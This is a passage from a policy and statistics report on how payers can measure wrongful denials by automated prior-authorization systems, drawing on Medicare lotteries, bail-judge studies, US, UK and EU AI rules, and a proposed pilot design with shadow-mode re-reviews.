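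Patients could still switch plans, and those who needed a restricted drug had a reason to. The researchers therefore grouped people by the plan Medicare had randomly assigned them, not the plan they ended up in, and corrected for the switching. For example, if a drug has 1,000 users per 100,000 people assigned to an unrestricted plan and 755 per 100,000 assigned to a restricted one, the gap is 245. Assignment to a restricted plan raised the chance of facing the restriction by 91 percentage points, so this gap understates the restriction's effect. Dividing 245 by 0.91 gives 269 fewer users per 100,000, a reduction of 26.9%.

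The lottery assigned people to plans, but insurers chose which drugs to restrict. An insurer that restricts one drug may also restrict its competitors, which would push some patients back to the first drug. Brot and colleagues adjusted for this, and the estimate remained similar when they allowed for other differences between plans. In the year before the lottery, the two groups had used the drugs at almost identical rates.

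Prior authorization reduced the share of people using a drug by 26.9%, the days of treatment by 33.8% and spending on the drug by 21.9%. Patients replaced about half of the lost use with another drug in the same class and did not replace the other half with any drug in the class. The substitutes were so much cheaper that they offset only 13.5% of the savings.

Brot and colleagues then used a model of how doctors and patients choose among drugs to estimate that, without any prior authorization, drug spending would rise by about $96 per person per year, or 3.6%. They estimated the corresponding paperwork cost at $9.76. They had no data on paperwork, so they took a cost of $22.48 per request from an industry survey and assumed that insurers reject 4% of requests. Their published average of 0.299 restricted drugs per person would give about $7 instead, but both figures are small next to $96.

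These results apply to the drugs that insurers had chosen to restrict, mostly expensive ones that few people take. When the researchers simulated restrictions on every other covered drug, the paperwork cost more than the restrictions saved, and 91% of the deterred patients took no substitute. A payer that tests a gatekeeper on a few well-chosen services can't assume that it will keep saving money as it adds more services.

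### How many patients never asked

The data include filled prescriptions but not requests or refusals, so the study has no count of wrongful denials. Still, its numbers allow a rough estimate of how much of the drop in use came from refusals.

Suppose 1,000 people would use a drug if it were unrestricted, and 731 use it under prior authorization. If insurers reject 4% of requests, then about 761 people asked and 30 were refused. The other 239, almost nine-tenths of those who went without the drug, never asked. Even with a rejection rate of 15%, the highest the researchers considered, about half of those who went without the drug never asked.

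This fits AcademyHealth's view that prior authorization works mainly by deterring requests. Brot and colleagues suggest that many patients learn of the restriction at the pharmacy counter and never go back to the doctor. An auditor who re-decided every refusal in the example would review 30 cases and miss 239, some of which the plan would have approved. The lottery includes both groups because it compares everyone assigned to the two sets of plans, whether or not they made a request.

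### Whether the lost drugs were worth having

A lottery can measure how much drug use fell, but not whether patients needed the drugs they lost. Economists often value a product by what people would pay for it, which is hard here because subsidized patients pay almost nothing. Brot and colleagues therefore followed 29,733 people as they joined the subsidy program. Their price for the kinds of drugs that plans restrict fell by about $192 per prescription, and the share using such a drug rose by 18.3%. On that basis, prior authorization reduces use as much as raising the price from zero to $441 would.

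The researchers then assumed a straight-line relationship between price and use, which means patients' willingness to pay is spread evenly from nothing to about $1,640 per prescription. The value of the lost drugs depends on which patients lost them. The middle column is calculated from the study's figures.

| Who goes without the drug | Average value of a prescription | Value lost per person per year |
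|---|---|---|
| Those who value it least | About $220 | $55.53 |
| A random mix | About $820 | $206.60 |
| Those who value it most | About $1,420 | $357.68 |

Prior authorization saves $86 per person per year after paperwork costs. It therefore produces a net gain if it deters the patients who value the drugs least, and a large net loss if it deters patients at random. The lottery can't show which is closer to the truth, because nobody knows how much each deterred patient valued the drug.

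Other assumptions give very different answers. When the researchers estimated a separate line for each class of drugs, the loss was only $19 to $70, though this estimate was imprecise. When they valued the drugs by doctors' willingness to do $22 of paperwork, it fell to between $1 and $5. The main estimates all fit a line to a price change of $192 and extend it to prices eight times as high. What a poor patient would pay for a drug depends on how much money the patient has, as well as on how much the drug would help. A January 2023 abstract of *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* concluded that the savings probably exceeded what patients would pay, but the 2024 draft leaves the question open.

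Some evidence suggests that the restrictions fell on less important treatment. They had smaller effects on drug classes that the researchers expected to have large benefits, such as antidepressants and drugs that prevent blood clots. Substitutes replaced 79% of the lost use among patients with at least five chronic conditions, compared with 38% among patients with none. However, the effect was slightly larger for drugs recommended by NICE, Britain's assessment body, though that estimate is too imprecise to be strong evidence.

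The direct evidence on health is weak. Brot and colleagues measured how many of the drugs each person took in the previous year would need authorization under the newly assigned plan. Moving from none to all of them lowered the estimated death rate by 3.1%, but the data are consistent with anything from a 20.1% fall to a 13.8% rise. A 13.8% rise would mean roughly three more deaths a year for every 1,000 people. Randomization removes bias from the comparison, but as in the ambulance evaluation, the effect is probably too small to detect easily, because a restriction affects few of a person's drugs, half of the lost use goes to substitutes, and most drugs take years to affect survival.

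### Medicare's lottery for joint replacements

Medicare has also used random assignment deliberately. In April 2016 CMS began a trial that made hospitals responsible for the cost of hip, knee and ankle replacements, from surgery until 90 days after the patient went home. A hospital earned a bonus if its patients' care cost less than a target, and could owe money if it cost more. Hospitals therefore had a reason similar to a gatekeeper's to steer patients away from expensive rehabilitation hospitals, although they don't refuse claims as a gatekeeper usually does.

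Markovitz, Lahiri and colleagues (2025) report in *CMS Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement Model* that CMS randomly selected 67 of 171 eligible metropolitan areas and required nearly all hospitals in them to take part. The other areas became the comparison group. CMS sorted the areas into eight groups by population and past spending and drew from each, giving high-spending areas better odds. The odds ranged from 32% for small, low-spending areas to 50% for small, high-spending ones. Because hospitals couldn't volunteer or decline, the trial included those that expected to lose money. Finkelstein, Ji and colleagues (2018) used the random assignment to publish first-year results while the trial was still running.

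CMS then weakened its experiment in 2018 by keeping participation compulsory only in the 34 areas with the highest past spending. By the final years, 29 areas remained in the program, and the evaluators had cut the comparison group to 41 areas to match.

CMS's *Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement Model Evaluation* (2025) estimates that the program saved Medicare $112.7 million over its sixth and seventh years. Payments fell by $975 per patient, more than half of it from less use of rehabilitation hospitals. Emergency visits, readmissions, complications and deaths changed by similar amounts in both groups. These measures all come from Medicare claims, so a patient who went home too early and couldn't manage the stairs would show up in them only if he sought care.

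The savings are less certain than the total suggests. In *Certification of Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement Expansion*, Spitalnic (2026) reports a 3.4% reduction in spending per patient with a p-value of 0.12, so a program with no effect would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about 12% of the time. When the actuary's office adjusted the sample to resemble hospitals nationwide, the reduction shrank to 1.6% and the p-value rose to 0.47. Spitalnic attributes the weak result to the small number of low-spending participants, most of which CMS had released in 2018.

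Spitalnic still certified that an expansion would not raise spending, mainly because the price targets include a discount that should save about 0.6% even if hospitals change nothing. CMS (2026) announced on July 31 that most hospitals must join starting in January 2028.

CMS still uses random selection in payment programs. It chose the mandatory areas for the Transforming Episode Accountability Model by stratified random sampling, according to the *Geographic areas* section of the Code of Federal Regulations. That program began on January 1, 2026, the same day as WISeR.

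CMS chose the WISeR states for ease of comparison, the volume of services, geographic variety and the presence of the targeted services, rather than at random, according to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) adds that each state has neighbors in the same claims-processing region for comparison. This is sensible because the same contractor then handles claims on both sides, but it doesn't remove other differences, such as the WISeR states' unusually high use of the targeted procedures.

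Choosing the six states at random would have helped only a little, because with so few states, chance can leave the two groups quite different. CMS could instead have randomized metropolitan areas, as it did for joint replacements, or doctors within each state.

### Warning letters to heavy prescribers

Medicare has also randomized individual doctors. In one trial, it sent letters to 5,055 primary care doctors who prescribed unusually large amounts of quetiapine, an antipsychotic that doctors often give to people with dementia to calm them, despite the risks. Medicare randomly assigned 2,527 of the doctors to get three letters warning that their prescribing was high, and 2,528 to get a placebo letter on an unrelated subject. Both groups heard from Medicare, so a difference between them could be attributed to the warning. In 2018 the economist Adam Sacarny and colleagues reported that the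 warned doctors prescribed about 11% fewer days of quetiapine over nine months.

*Physician Antipsychotic Overprescribing Letters and Cognitive, Behavioral, and Physical Health Outcomes*, a later analysis of the same trial, examines whether the letters harmed patients, a check that a payer judging them by savings could have skipped. It covers 92,874 people with dementia whom these doctors were treating when the trial began. About 22,000 lived in nursing homes, which regularly assess residents' memory and behavior, so the researchers could look for agitation and confusion, which may never lead to a bill. The letters reduced quetiapine use, and the researchers detected no harm to patients' thinking, behavior or physical health.

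The result is reassuring about patients as a whole but less informative about the few who stopped the drug, because patients averaged only 10 to 12 days of quetiapine per quarter and most weren't taking it at any given time. If their use also fell by a tenth, that would be about one day per patient per quarter. A letter also lets the doctor keep prescribing to a patient who needs the drug. A gatekeeper that refuses payment might do more harm for the same reduction in use.

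### Using strict and lenient decision-makers

Researchers can partly work around the selective labels problem, the missing results for refused cases, and many of their methods rely on chance. One method compares officials who differ in strictness. If an office assigns cases at random, each official gets the same mix on average, so the results of cases the lenient official approved provide some evidence about cases the strict one refused.

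Suppose two bail judges each receive 1,000 defendants at random. The lenient judge releases 900 and the strict one 800. Researchers then use an algorithm to choose, from the lenient judge's 900 releases, the 100 with the highest predicted risk for detention. That leaves 800 released, the same number as under the strict judge.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Lenient judge plus algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
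| Released | 900 | 800 | 800 |
| Failed to return to court | 90 | 72 | 60 |
| Returned to court | 810 | 728 | 740 |

We can count the algorithm's failures because the lenient judge released all of these people and the court knows who came back. At the same level of strictness, the algorithm has 12 fewer failures than the strict judge. The table also shows the harm from strictness. Both judges received the same mix of defendants, so the strict judge must have detained about 82 more people who would have returned.

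Jon Kleinberg and colleagues applied this method to New York City bail decisions in 2018. They estimated that an algorithm could cut crime among defendants awaiting trial by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to 42% fewer people without increasing crime.

The method gives no information about the 100 defendants whom even the lenient judge detained. An insurer using it would likewise learn nothing about requests that all its reviewers refuse. If a software rule refuses the same requests everywhere, the insurer has no lenient reviewer for comparison.

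### Randomizing whether an official sees the advice

A more direct approach is to randomize the algorithm's advice. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analyzed the first randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment, which scores a defendant's risk of missing court or committing a new crime. The judge saw the score only in randomly chosen cases. In preliminary data, the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Imai and Jiang also found that its recommendations might be too severe unless one gives great weight to preventing new crimes.

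Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues took the analysis further in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) and found that seeing the score did not change how often the judge made mistakes. Their method can measure a change in wrongful refusals without a single result for anyone refused. For a payer, it rests on a simple identity:

proper requests = proper requests approved + wrongful denials

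If a lottery sends each incoming request to one of two gatekeepers, both receive about the same number of proper requests. So if one of them approves fewer proper requests, it must have wrongly denied about that many more.

Systems A and B from the first example each refused 1,500 of 10,000 requests. Suppose 8,600 of each system's requests were proper.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 8,500 | 8,500 |
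| Approvals that auditors find proper | 8,450 | 8,000 |
| Approvals that auditors find improper | 50 | 500 |

An audit of approvals alone can show the difference between these systems, which the savings and overturn rates couldn't. B approved 450 fewer proper requests and therefore made 450 more wrongful denials. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 100. Payers already audit claims they have paid, so they could do this without reopening any denied files.

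The comparison gives only the difference in wrongful denials between the two systems, though. That difference would be the same whether they made 150 and 600 or 1,000 and 1,450, so auditors would have to re-decide some refusals to estimate the totals. The lottery must also take place after the request arrives. If doctors know in advance that their patients face the stricter system, fewer may submit requests, and the two groups of requests will no longer match.

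*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes trials that randomize single decisions, individual decision-makers or groups of them. The choice matters because people learn. A nurse who sees software advice on half of her cases may start to apply its logic to the other half, which would make the software appear to have little effect. Randomizing nurses avoids this but requires many of them. Randomizing offices also keeps colleagues from influencing each other across trial arms, but it leaves even fewer units to randomize.

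Trials of this kind could also test the clinician's check that WISeR requires before every refusal. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, reports that judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Some judges did better than the algorithm, while others did worse, partly because they jailed people with out-of-state addresses, a poor predictor of misconduct. If clinicians refused the same requests whether or not they saw the software's suggestion, a payer could conclude that they were judging independently. If refusals rose when they saw it, a second review of the additional refusals would show whether the software had helped clinicians catch improper requests or led them into mistakes.

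Where no lottery exists, researchers sometimes use a cutoff in the rules. *Managing Drug Use Through Administrative Burden* (Alpert and Sun, 2025) studies Medicaid rules that require prior authorization for a drug only for children on one side of an age limit. Children just above and below the limit are otherwise very similar. The result applies only to children near that age, but a payer can get it using rules it already has.

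### The objection to lotteries

Public agencies owe equal treatment to people with equal claims, and a lottery deliberately treats some of them differently. If the new gatekeeper wrongly refuses people, chance will have decided who suffered. These people also did not volunteer. The Congressional Research Service notes that neither patients nor doctors can opt out of WISeR.

A staggered rollout already treats people differently. From December 2014, a dialysis patient in New Jersey needed approval for repeated ambulance rides, while patients in most of the country didn't until 2021 or 2022. An Oklahoman now needs approval for a back injection that a Kansan can get without it. In both cases, officials decided who went first. A lottery would have exposed no more people to the new system, given everyone eligible the same chance of going first, and produced better evidence about whether to continue.

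This reply is convincing only when the payer would introduce the system gradually anyway and doesn't yet know whether it is harmful. Random assignment would not have excused expanding Robodebt further in 2017, when the department already knew that averaging income could create false debts.

Randomizing areas instead of individuals can also reduce the unfairness. Two people with identical claims at the same counter would reasonably resent being treated differently because of a coin toss, and assigning whole areas avoids that. But this design needs more people to detect the same effect.

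A payer could approve a small random share of the requests its gatekeeper would refuse and follow the patients, without denying anyone care the gatekeeper would approve. If system B did this for 5% of its 1,500 refusals, it would pay $75,000 for 75 more services. Lenders can do the same with applicants they would normally turn down. However, a public payer may lack the legal power to cover care outside its rules. No one should have unnecessary surgery just to produce data, so the approach suits a wheelchair or a scan better than a spinal implant.

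## What official rules ask of a pilot before it expands

CMS chose to run its lottery for joint replacements, but no general rule requires a payer to do the same. The main rules in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union also don't require a payer to count wrongful denials before expanding a gatekeeper beyond a pilot. Some call for evidence that could include such a count, while others call only for a person to take part in the decision.

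| Rule or guidance | Applies to | What must exist before wider use |
|---|---|---|
| White House memo M-25-21 | AI in US federal agencies | Tests, an impact assessment and an official's signature, if the AI counts as high-impact |
| Section 1115A(c), the test the ambulance pilot passed | Medicare payment and care pilots | Findings on spending, quality and benefits |
| CMS reporting rule | Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and some other payers | Nothing, but payers publish denial and appeal rates every year |
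| State laws on AI in coverage decisions | Insurers that states regulate | Nothing, but a clinician must review denials |
| UK evaluation guidance (advice only) | Government departments | An estimate of what the tool changed |
| EU AI Act | Public benefit agencies and their suppliers, among others | Tests against metrics set in advance and an assessment of effects on people's rights |

### The federal memo on high-impact AI

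The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, in April 2025. The memo replaced one from the Biden administration and directs agencies to adopt AI faster and to control the uses that could do the most harm.

OMB calls AI high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's health, insurance or access to government services. It presumes that AI is high-impact when used for several kinds of gatekeeping, including allocating care under public insurance, controlling health insurance costs, deciding benefit claims and detecting benefit fraud. Amsterdam's Smart Check would have fallen into the last group if a federal agency had run it.

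Robodebt would not have counted as AI under OMB's definition, which leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt's division of annual income by 26 is such a rule, and so is Cigna's list of procedures and diagnoses.

For high-impact AI, agencies must:

- test the system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes
- complete an impact assessment
- monitor performance and look for adverse effects
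- train the staff who use it
- provide suitable human oversight
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

The impact assessment comes closest to the evidence a payer would want before expanding. In it, the agency compares the expected benefit with its existing process, describes possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and summarizes the costs and expected savings. A reviewer who works at the agency but took no part in development then checks the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.

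The assessment therefore has a separate place for savings but none for wrongful denials. A careful agency would still count wrongful denials in its testing, but a less careful one could test whether the software agrees with past staff decisions, as CVS did with its approval model. That test would treat old wrongful denials as correct answers.

An agency that can't carry out the practices must stop using the AI. Its chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing, but only if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations.

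### The exemption for pilots

Pilots are exempt from all of these practices if they meet four conditions:

- The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
- The agency's chief AI officer certifies that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- When possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed choice.
- The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

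The exemption makes sense because an agency often can't learn how a system performs on real cases without trying it on some. But OMB doesn't cap the number of people or months, so an agency could argue that a pilot like WISeR, which covers six states for six years, is limited. OMB also doesn't require a pilot to produce any particular evidence. Once a high-impact system no longer qualifies for the exemption, the agency must complete the tests and the assessment, but it can do so without reporting what happened to the people who were refused during the pilot.

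The opt-out condition protects people but can weaken the evidence. If patients who expect a refusal leave the pilot, those who remain will have easier cases, and the gatekeeper will look more accurate than it would if everyone took part. WISeR avoids this problem because neither patients nor doctors can opt out. The words "when possible" in the condition may allow this. An agency that offers a choice could hold its lottery among the people who agree to take part, but the result would then apply only to people like them.

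### When a clinician's review removes the duty to test

OMB states that AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, but it must be a principal basis for that decision. Agencies have read "principal basis" narrowly. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, listed nearly 450 uses of AI in its 2025 inventory and classed two as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* The Department of Veterans Affairs classed 59% of its uses as high-impact.

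The health department's two entries in the 2025 inventory are both identity checks, one for adults who apply to care for unaccompanied migrant children and the other a CMS test. WISeR isn't listed, but it began on January 1, 2026, so its absence doesn't show how CMS classifies it.

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, set out the narrow reading of "principal basis". FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports OPM's view that AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. OPM added that human oversight alone doesn't exempt a system, because the official's own review has to justify the decision.

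OPM wrote about hiring, but the same reasoning could apply to WISeR, where a clinician must confirm every refusal. If CMS adopted it, the vendors' software might not count as high-impact, in which case CMS would not have to test it under the memo. That would be reasonable if the clinicians decide independently. But if they agree with 98% of the software's suggested refusals, the software may be very accurate or the clinicians may be deferring to it, and only testing would show which. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, told FedScoop that a tool can strongly affect an outcome without being labeled high-impact.

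Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put the practices in place. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. The Department of Energy had reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, which exempted them. The health department had not posted an updated inventory.

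The memo was still in force in late August, when OPM based its hiring advice on it. OMB's list of memoranda shows no replacement through late June 2026.

### What payers must publish

CMS's 2024 Interoperability and Prior Authorization rule (CMS-0057-F) covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program and plans sold on the federal marketplace. It doesn't cover traditional Medicare, so it produces no figures on WISeR's vendors.

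Since 2026, each payer has had to post figures for the previous calendar year on its website. CMS's *Prior Authorization Metrics Reporting* lists the required ones:

- the shares of standard and urgent requests approved and denied
- the share of appealed standard denials that the payer reversed
- the share of requests approved after an extended review
- the average and median response times

The figures combine all medical services but exclude drugs. Payers had until March 31, 2026 to post the first set, which covers 2025. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the figures from the largest insurers. The rates in this table are for standard requests.

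| | Medicare Advantage | Medicaid managed care | Federal marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| Lowest and highest denial rate among insurers | 5% and 17% | 2% and 23% | 3% and 25% |
| Appealed denials reversed | 67% | 47% | 43% |
| Lowest and highest reversal rate among insurers | 40% and over 90% | 22% and 81% | 16% and 54% |

The median response time was about a day in all three markets, but half of all requests took longer, and a fast refusal can still be wrong.

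Payers had to publish percentages but not the numbers behind them. In CMS's sample figures for payers, a plan receives 50,000 requests, denies 10,000, gets 5,000 appeals and reverses 3,000 denials, so it must publish a denial rate of 20% and a reversal rate of 60%. A plan with the same number of requests and denials that received only five appeals and reversed three would publish the same percentages. KFF notes that a reversal rate of 0% can mean that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed.

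The denial rate also depends on which services need approval. Suppose a pilot refuses 300 of 1,000 requests for scans. The payer then extends the system to 4,000 routine requests and refuses 40 of them. The overall denial rate falls from 30% to 6.8%, though the payer refuses as many scans as before. Exempting doctors with good records raises the denial rate, because their requests, which are mostly approved, drop out of the count.

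An overall denial rate can also hide a change in one type of service, as UnitedHealthcare's did. KFF reports that CMS is running a voluntary pilot to collect Medicare Advantage figures by type of service and plans to require this reporting from the 2027 plan year.

The rule could also make denials easier to contest, because payers must now give a specific reason for denying a request, according to CMS's *Prior Authorization API*.

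In April 2026, CMS (2026) proposed requiring payers to publish the number of requests as well as the percentages, and the number still denied after appeal. Anyone could then work out how many denials nobody had appealed. In CMS's sample, 10,000 denials minus 3,000 reversed and 2,000 upheld on appeal leaves 5,000 that no one had re-examined. The published figures would not show how many of those were wrongful. A CMS web page last updated on September 21, 2026 still described the rule as a proposal.

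A bill in Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests of certain types they approved or denied using technology such as AI. If the denial rate for those requests differed sharply from the rate for the rest, that would be a reason to review some of the files, though the software may receive different cases than staff do.

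Massachusetts has already used more detailed figures to change its rules. In 2025 it made insurers report numbers as well as percentages for each service, and it later banned prior authorization for many services within insurers' networks. According to KFF, some of these services, such as physical therapy, had many requests and high approval rates. High approval rates suggest that few requests are improper, so a regulator can drop a prior authorization requirement without knowing how many denials were wrong.

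### State laws that put a clinician in charge

*WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, summarizes laws that several states have passed to stop insurers from leaving denials to software. Maryland and Nebraska bar insurers from denying, delaying or modifying care based solely on an AI tool or algorithm. Indiana bars insurers from using automated systems to reduce a claim's payment on medical necessity grounds unless a person has reviewed the patient's record.

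Arizona's law, HB 2175, regulates the reviewer's work more closely. Clinical staff must "individually review" every prior authorization denial, so signing a batch without opening the files would break the law. Medical directors must reach their own view of each case and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source." Besides AI, that last phrase would apply to a recommendation from a nurse or vendor, or the output of a simple checklist, which OMB's memo would not cover.

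A state inspector could check compliance with the Arizona law by looking at an insurer's records of which files a doctor opened and for how long. This would catch reviews lasting about a second, as at Cigna, but not a doctor who reads every file for five minutes and still refuses proper requests. Human reviewers can also disagree about the same file, as Humana's did. The word "solely" in the law leaves room for a doctor to read the software's summary, glance at one other page and agree.

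California's SB 1120 goes further by requiring insurers to review their tools' performance and outcomes periodically to improve accuracy. An insurer could do this well by re-deciding a random sample of its denials, but the law doesn't require that method or make insurers publish the results.

State laws generally don't govern coverage decisions in Medicare Advantage or in health plans that employers fund themselves. According to KFF, those employer plans cover most workers who have insurance through a job, and no public data exist on their prior authorization decisions.

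### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, published in 2024, supplements the Magenta Book, the Treasury's manual on evaluating policy. It advises departments to estimate what an AI tool changed compared with what would have happened without it, and to use a randomized trial where they can. Of these documents, it comes closest to recommending the evidence a lottery provides, but departments don't have to follow it. Evaluators also choose which outcomes to measure, so a benefits office could run an excellent trial of processing times and fraud savings without reviewing any refused claims.

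The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding. It classifies AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including health care, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A narrower entry for private health insurers covers AI used to assess risk and set prices, but doesn't list refusing claims. Like OMB's memo, the Act is not meant to cover software that only applies rules written by people, so a European Robodebt would probably not be covered.

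The supplier of a high-risk system must test it against metrics and thresholds set in advance and disclose how accurate it is. A public body must also assess how the system is likely to affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. The Act doesn't specify which errors to measure, so a supplier could report overall accuracy. If 5% of applications are improper, a tool that approves everything is 95% accurate. A tool that catches every improper application but refuses 5% of the proper ones is 95.25% accurate, although it wrongly denies 475 of every 10,000 applications.

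The Act also regulates pilots more strictly than OMB does. To test a high-risk benefits system in real conditions before its release, a supplier needs a plan approved by a national authority and the informed consent of the people involved. It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, which makes the test similar to shadow mode. The test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more.

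These conditions would limit the harm from a bad gatekeeper, but they would also make some errors hard to measure. Amsterdam could not have scored enough applications, even in a year, to confirm the gap it found between men and women. Re-deciding a few hundred refusals would still be enough for a rough count of wrongful denials.

Under the EU AI Act as adopted, the duties for high-risk benefits systems were to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Under the proposed timetable, an agency could finish a pilot and expand the system nationwide before the duties applied to it.

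## A pilot design that could find wrongful denials

A payer may run a better pilot than these rules require. Suppose a public insurer pays for spinal injections and implanted nerve stimulators without reviewing them first, and wants to try prior authorization. A vendor's software will suggest a decision on each request, and a clinician must confirm every refusal, as in WISeR. The insurer has 300 clinics available for the pilot. Each treats 1,000 patients with chronic back pain, 150 of whom receive one of the services each year, at an average price of $4,000.

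Suppose also that the vendor will refuse 30% of requests and that 10% of those refusals will be wrongful. The insurer doesn't know this yet, and the pilot must be able to find out. All these figures are invented, but a payer can use its own in the same formulas.

### Three months in shadow mode

The pilot starts in shadow mode, with clinics treating and billing as before. The insurer collects the records behind a random sample of claims, removes anything written after the treatment, and sends the files to the vendor, whose software and clinicians decide each one as if it were a new request. The clinic gets paid regardless of the decision. *STEP* (2026), a paper on AI that reads tissue slides, calls this a silent trial when the system stays unchanged throughout.

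*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical accuracy scores, but far fewer checked the system's output against ground truth at the site. The choice of ground truth also matters. *The silent trial* describes a test of a kidney ultrasound model in which a kidney counted as obstructed if the patient had surgery, although surgery depends partly on the surgeon's judgment and the patient's wishes. An insurer that scored the vendor against its own past decisions would have a similar problem. In this design, independent reviewers instead re-decide a random sample of the cases the system would have refused.

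Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the formula for estimating a share *p* to within a margin *E* with 95% confidence:

n = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *E*²

For a wrongful share of 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384 re-reviewed refusals. The insurer rounds this up to 400. To produce 400 refusals, the vendor has to decide about 1,330 files, which is less than two weeks of services at the 300 clinics. A small pilot needs fewer re-reviews, because the sample would be a large part of all refusals. If the vendor made only 500 refusals, re-reviewing 218 would give the same precision.

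During these three months, shadow mode also avoids the selective labels problem, because every patient whom the vendor would have refused gets the treatment and the insurer can see how they do. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops methods for judging an algorithm's accuracy and fairness despite this problem, but the insurer doesn't need them while shadow mode lasts.

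It can't show how doctors will react. Some will send better records once a refusal costs them money, and others will stop asking. It can also miss technical faults that appear only in live use. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a tool that warns clinicians in Nairobi clinics about possible mistakes. OpenAI funded the project and helped to analyze it. The researchers didn't learn that the warnings were arriving too slowly to be useful until they sat with clinicians during normal work.

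### A lottery among clinics

If the vendor passes the shadow test and the insurer still doesn't know whether the gatekeeper does more good than harm, the insurer randomly chooses 150 of 300 clinics and requires them to request approval in advance for a year. The other 150 carry on as before.

*Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2023) advises randomizing the smallest unit that works. Patients are smaller units than clinics, but a doctor who must ask permission for one patient and not the next may start treating both the same way. Whole areas would be easier to administer, but there are too few of them. With three areas in each group, there are only 20 ways to assign them, so even the most lopsided result possible would occur by chance one time in ten. The paper recommends at least four units per group, and statistical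 corrections when there are fewer than about 40 in total.

Simple randomization can produce unbalanced groups even with many units. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomized 103 clinicians in the same Kenyan network to work with or without the warning tool. At one facility, 329 patients were in the tool group and 24 in the comparison group. Overall, treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, but after adjustment for clinician and facility, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. Chance could explain either difference. The insurer should therefore group its clinics by size and past use of the services, then randomize within each group. It should also check the system's logs, because a configuration error in the Kenyan trial briefly switched the tool on for some clinicians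 who weren't supposed to have it.

Shadow mode continues in the comparison clinics. The insurer keeps collecting the records behind a sample of those clinics' claims and mixes them into the vendor's ordinary queue, so the vendor's clinicians don't know which of their refusals will take effect. Korom and colleagues did something similar by running the tool invisibly for clinicians in their comparison group. The insurer needs this step to learn whom the vendor would have refused in the comparison clinics, and the next part of the design depends on that information.

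### Reading the files again

Each month, the insurer draws 100 refusals and 100 approvals at random from the pilot clinics. Reviewers see each file without the vendor's decision and apply the same written rules. Including approvals keeps reviewers from assuming that every file was refused, and it also reveals wrongful approvals. For unemployment insurance, the US Department of Labor similarly gives states separate random starting numbers each week to sample paid claims and each of the three kinds of denial, so that rarer decisions still get a full sample.

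Reviewers should work for neither the vendor nor the insurer's claims department. Federal Medicaid rules (eCFR) already require the people who review eligibility decisions to be "functionally and physically separate" from those who make them. The same rules require each state to re-review at least 200 denied or terminated Medicaid cases and 200 from the Children's Health Insurance Program (FindLaw's copy). If 10% of denials were wrongful, a sample of 200 would give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

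Reviewers can disagree about a file, so some files should go to two reviewers. Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians rate 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool, and about a quarter of the visits were each rated by two physicians. When a refusal is based on missing records, the reviewer should phone the doctor, as unemployment investigators phone employers.

The insurer will also want to know whether refusals get worse after the launch, for example because busy clinicians start to wave the software's suggestions through. To compare two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, Naqvi and colleagues give:

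n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

To distinguish a wrongful share of 5% from one of 10%, the insurer would need about 430 refusals each from shadow mode and live use (7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025). It would have 400 from shadow mode and would reach 430 from live use in the fifth month.

### Why health outcomes need so many people

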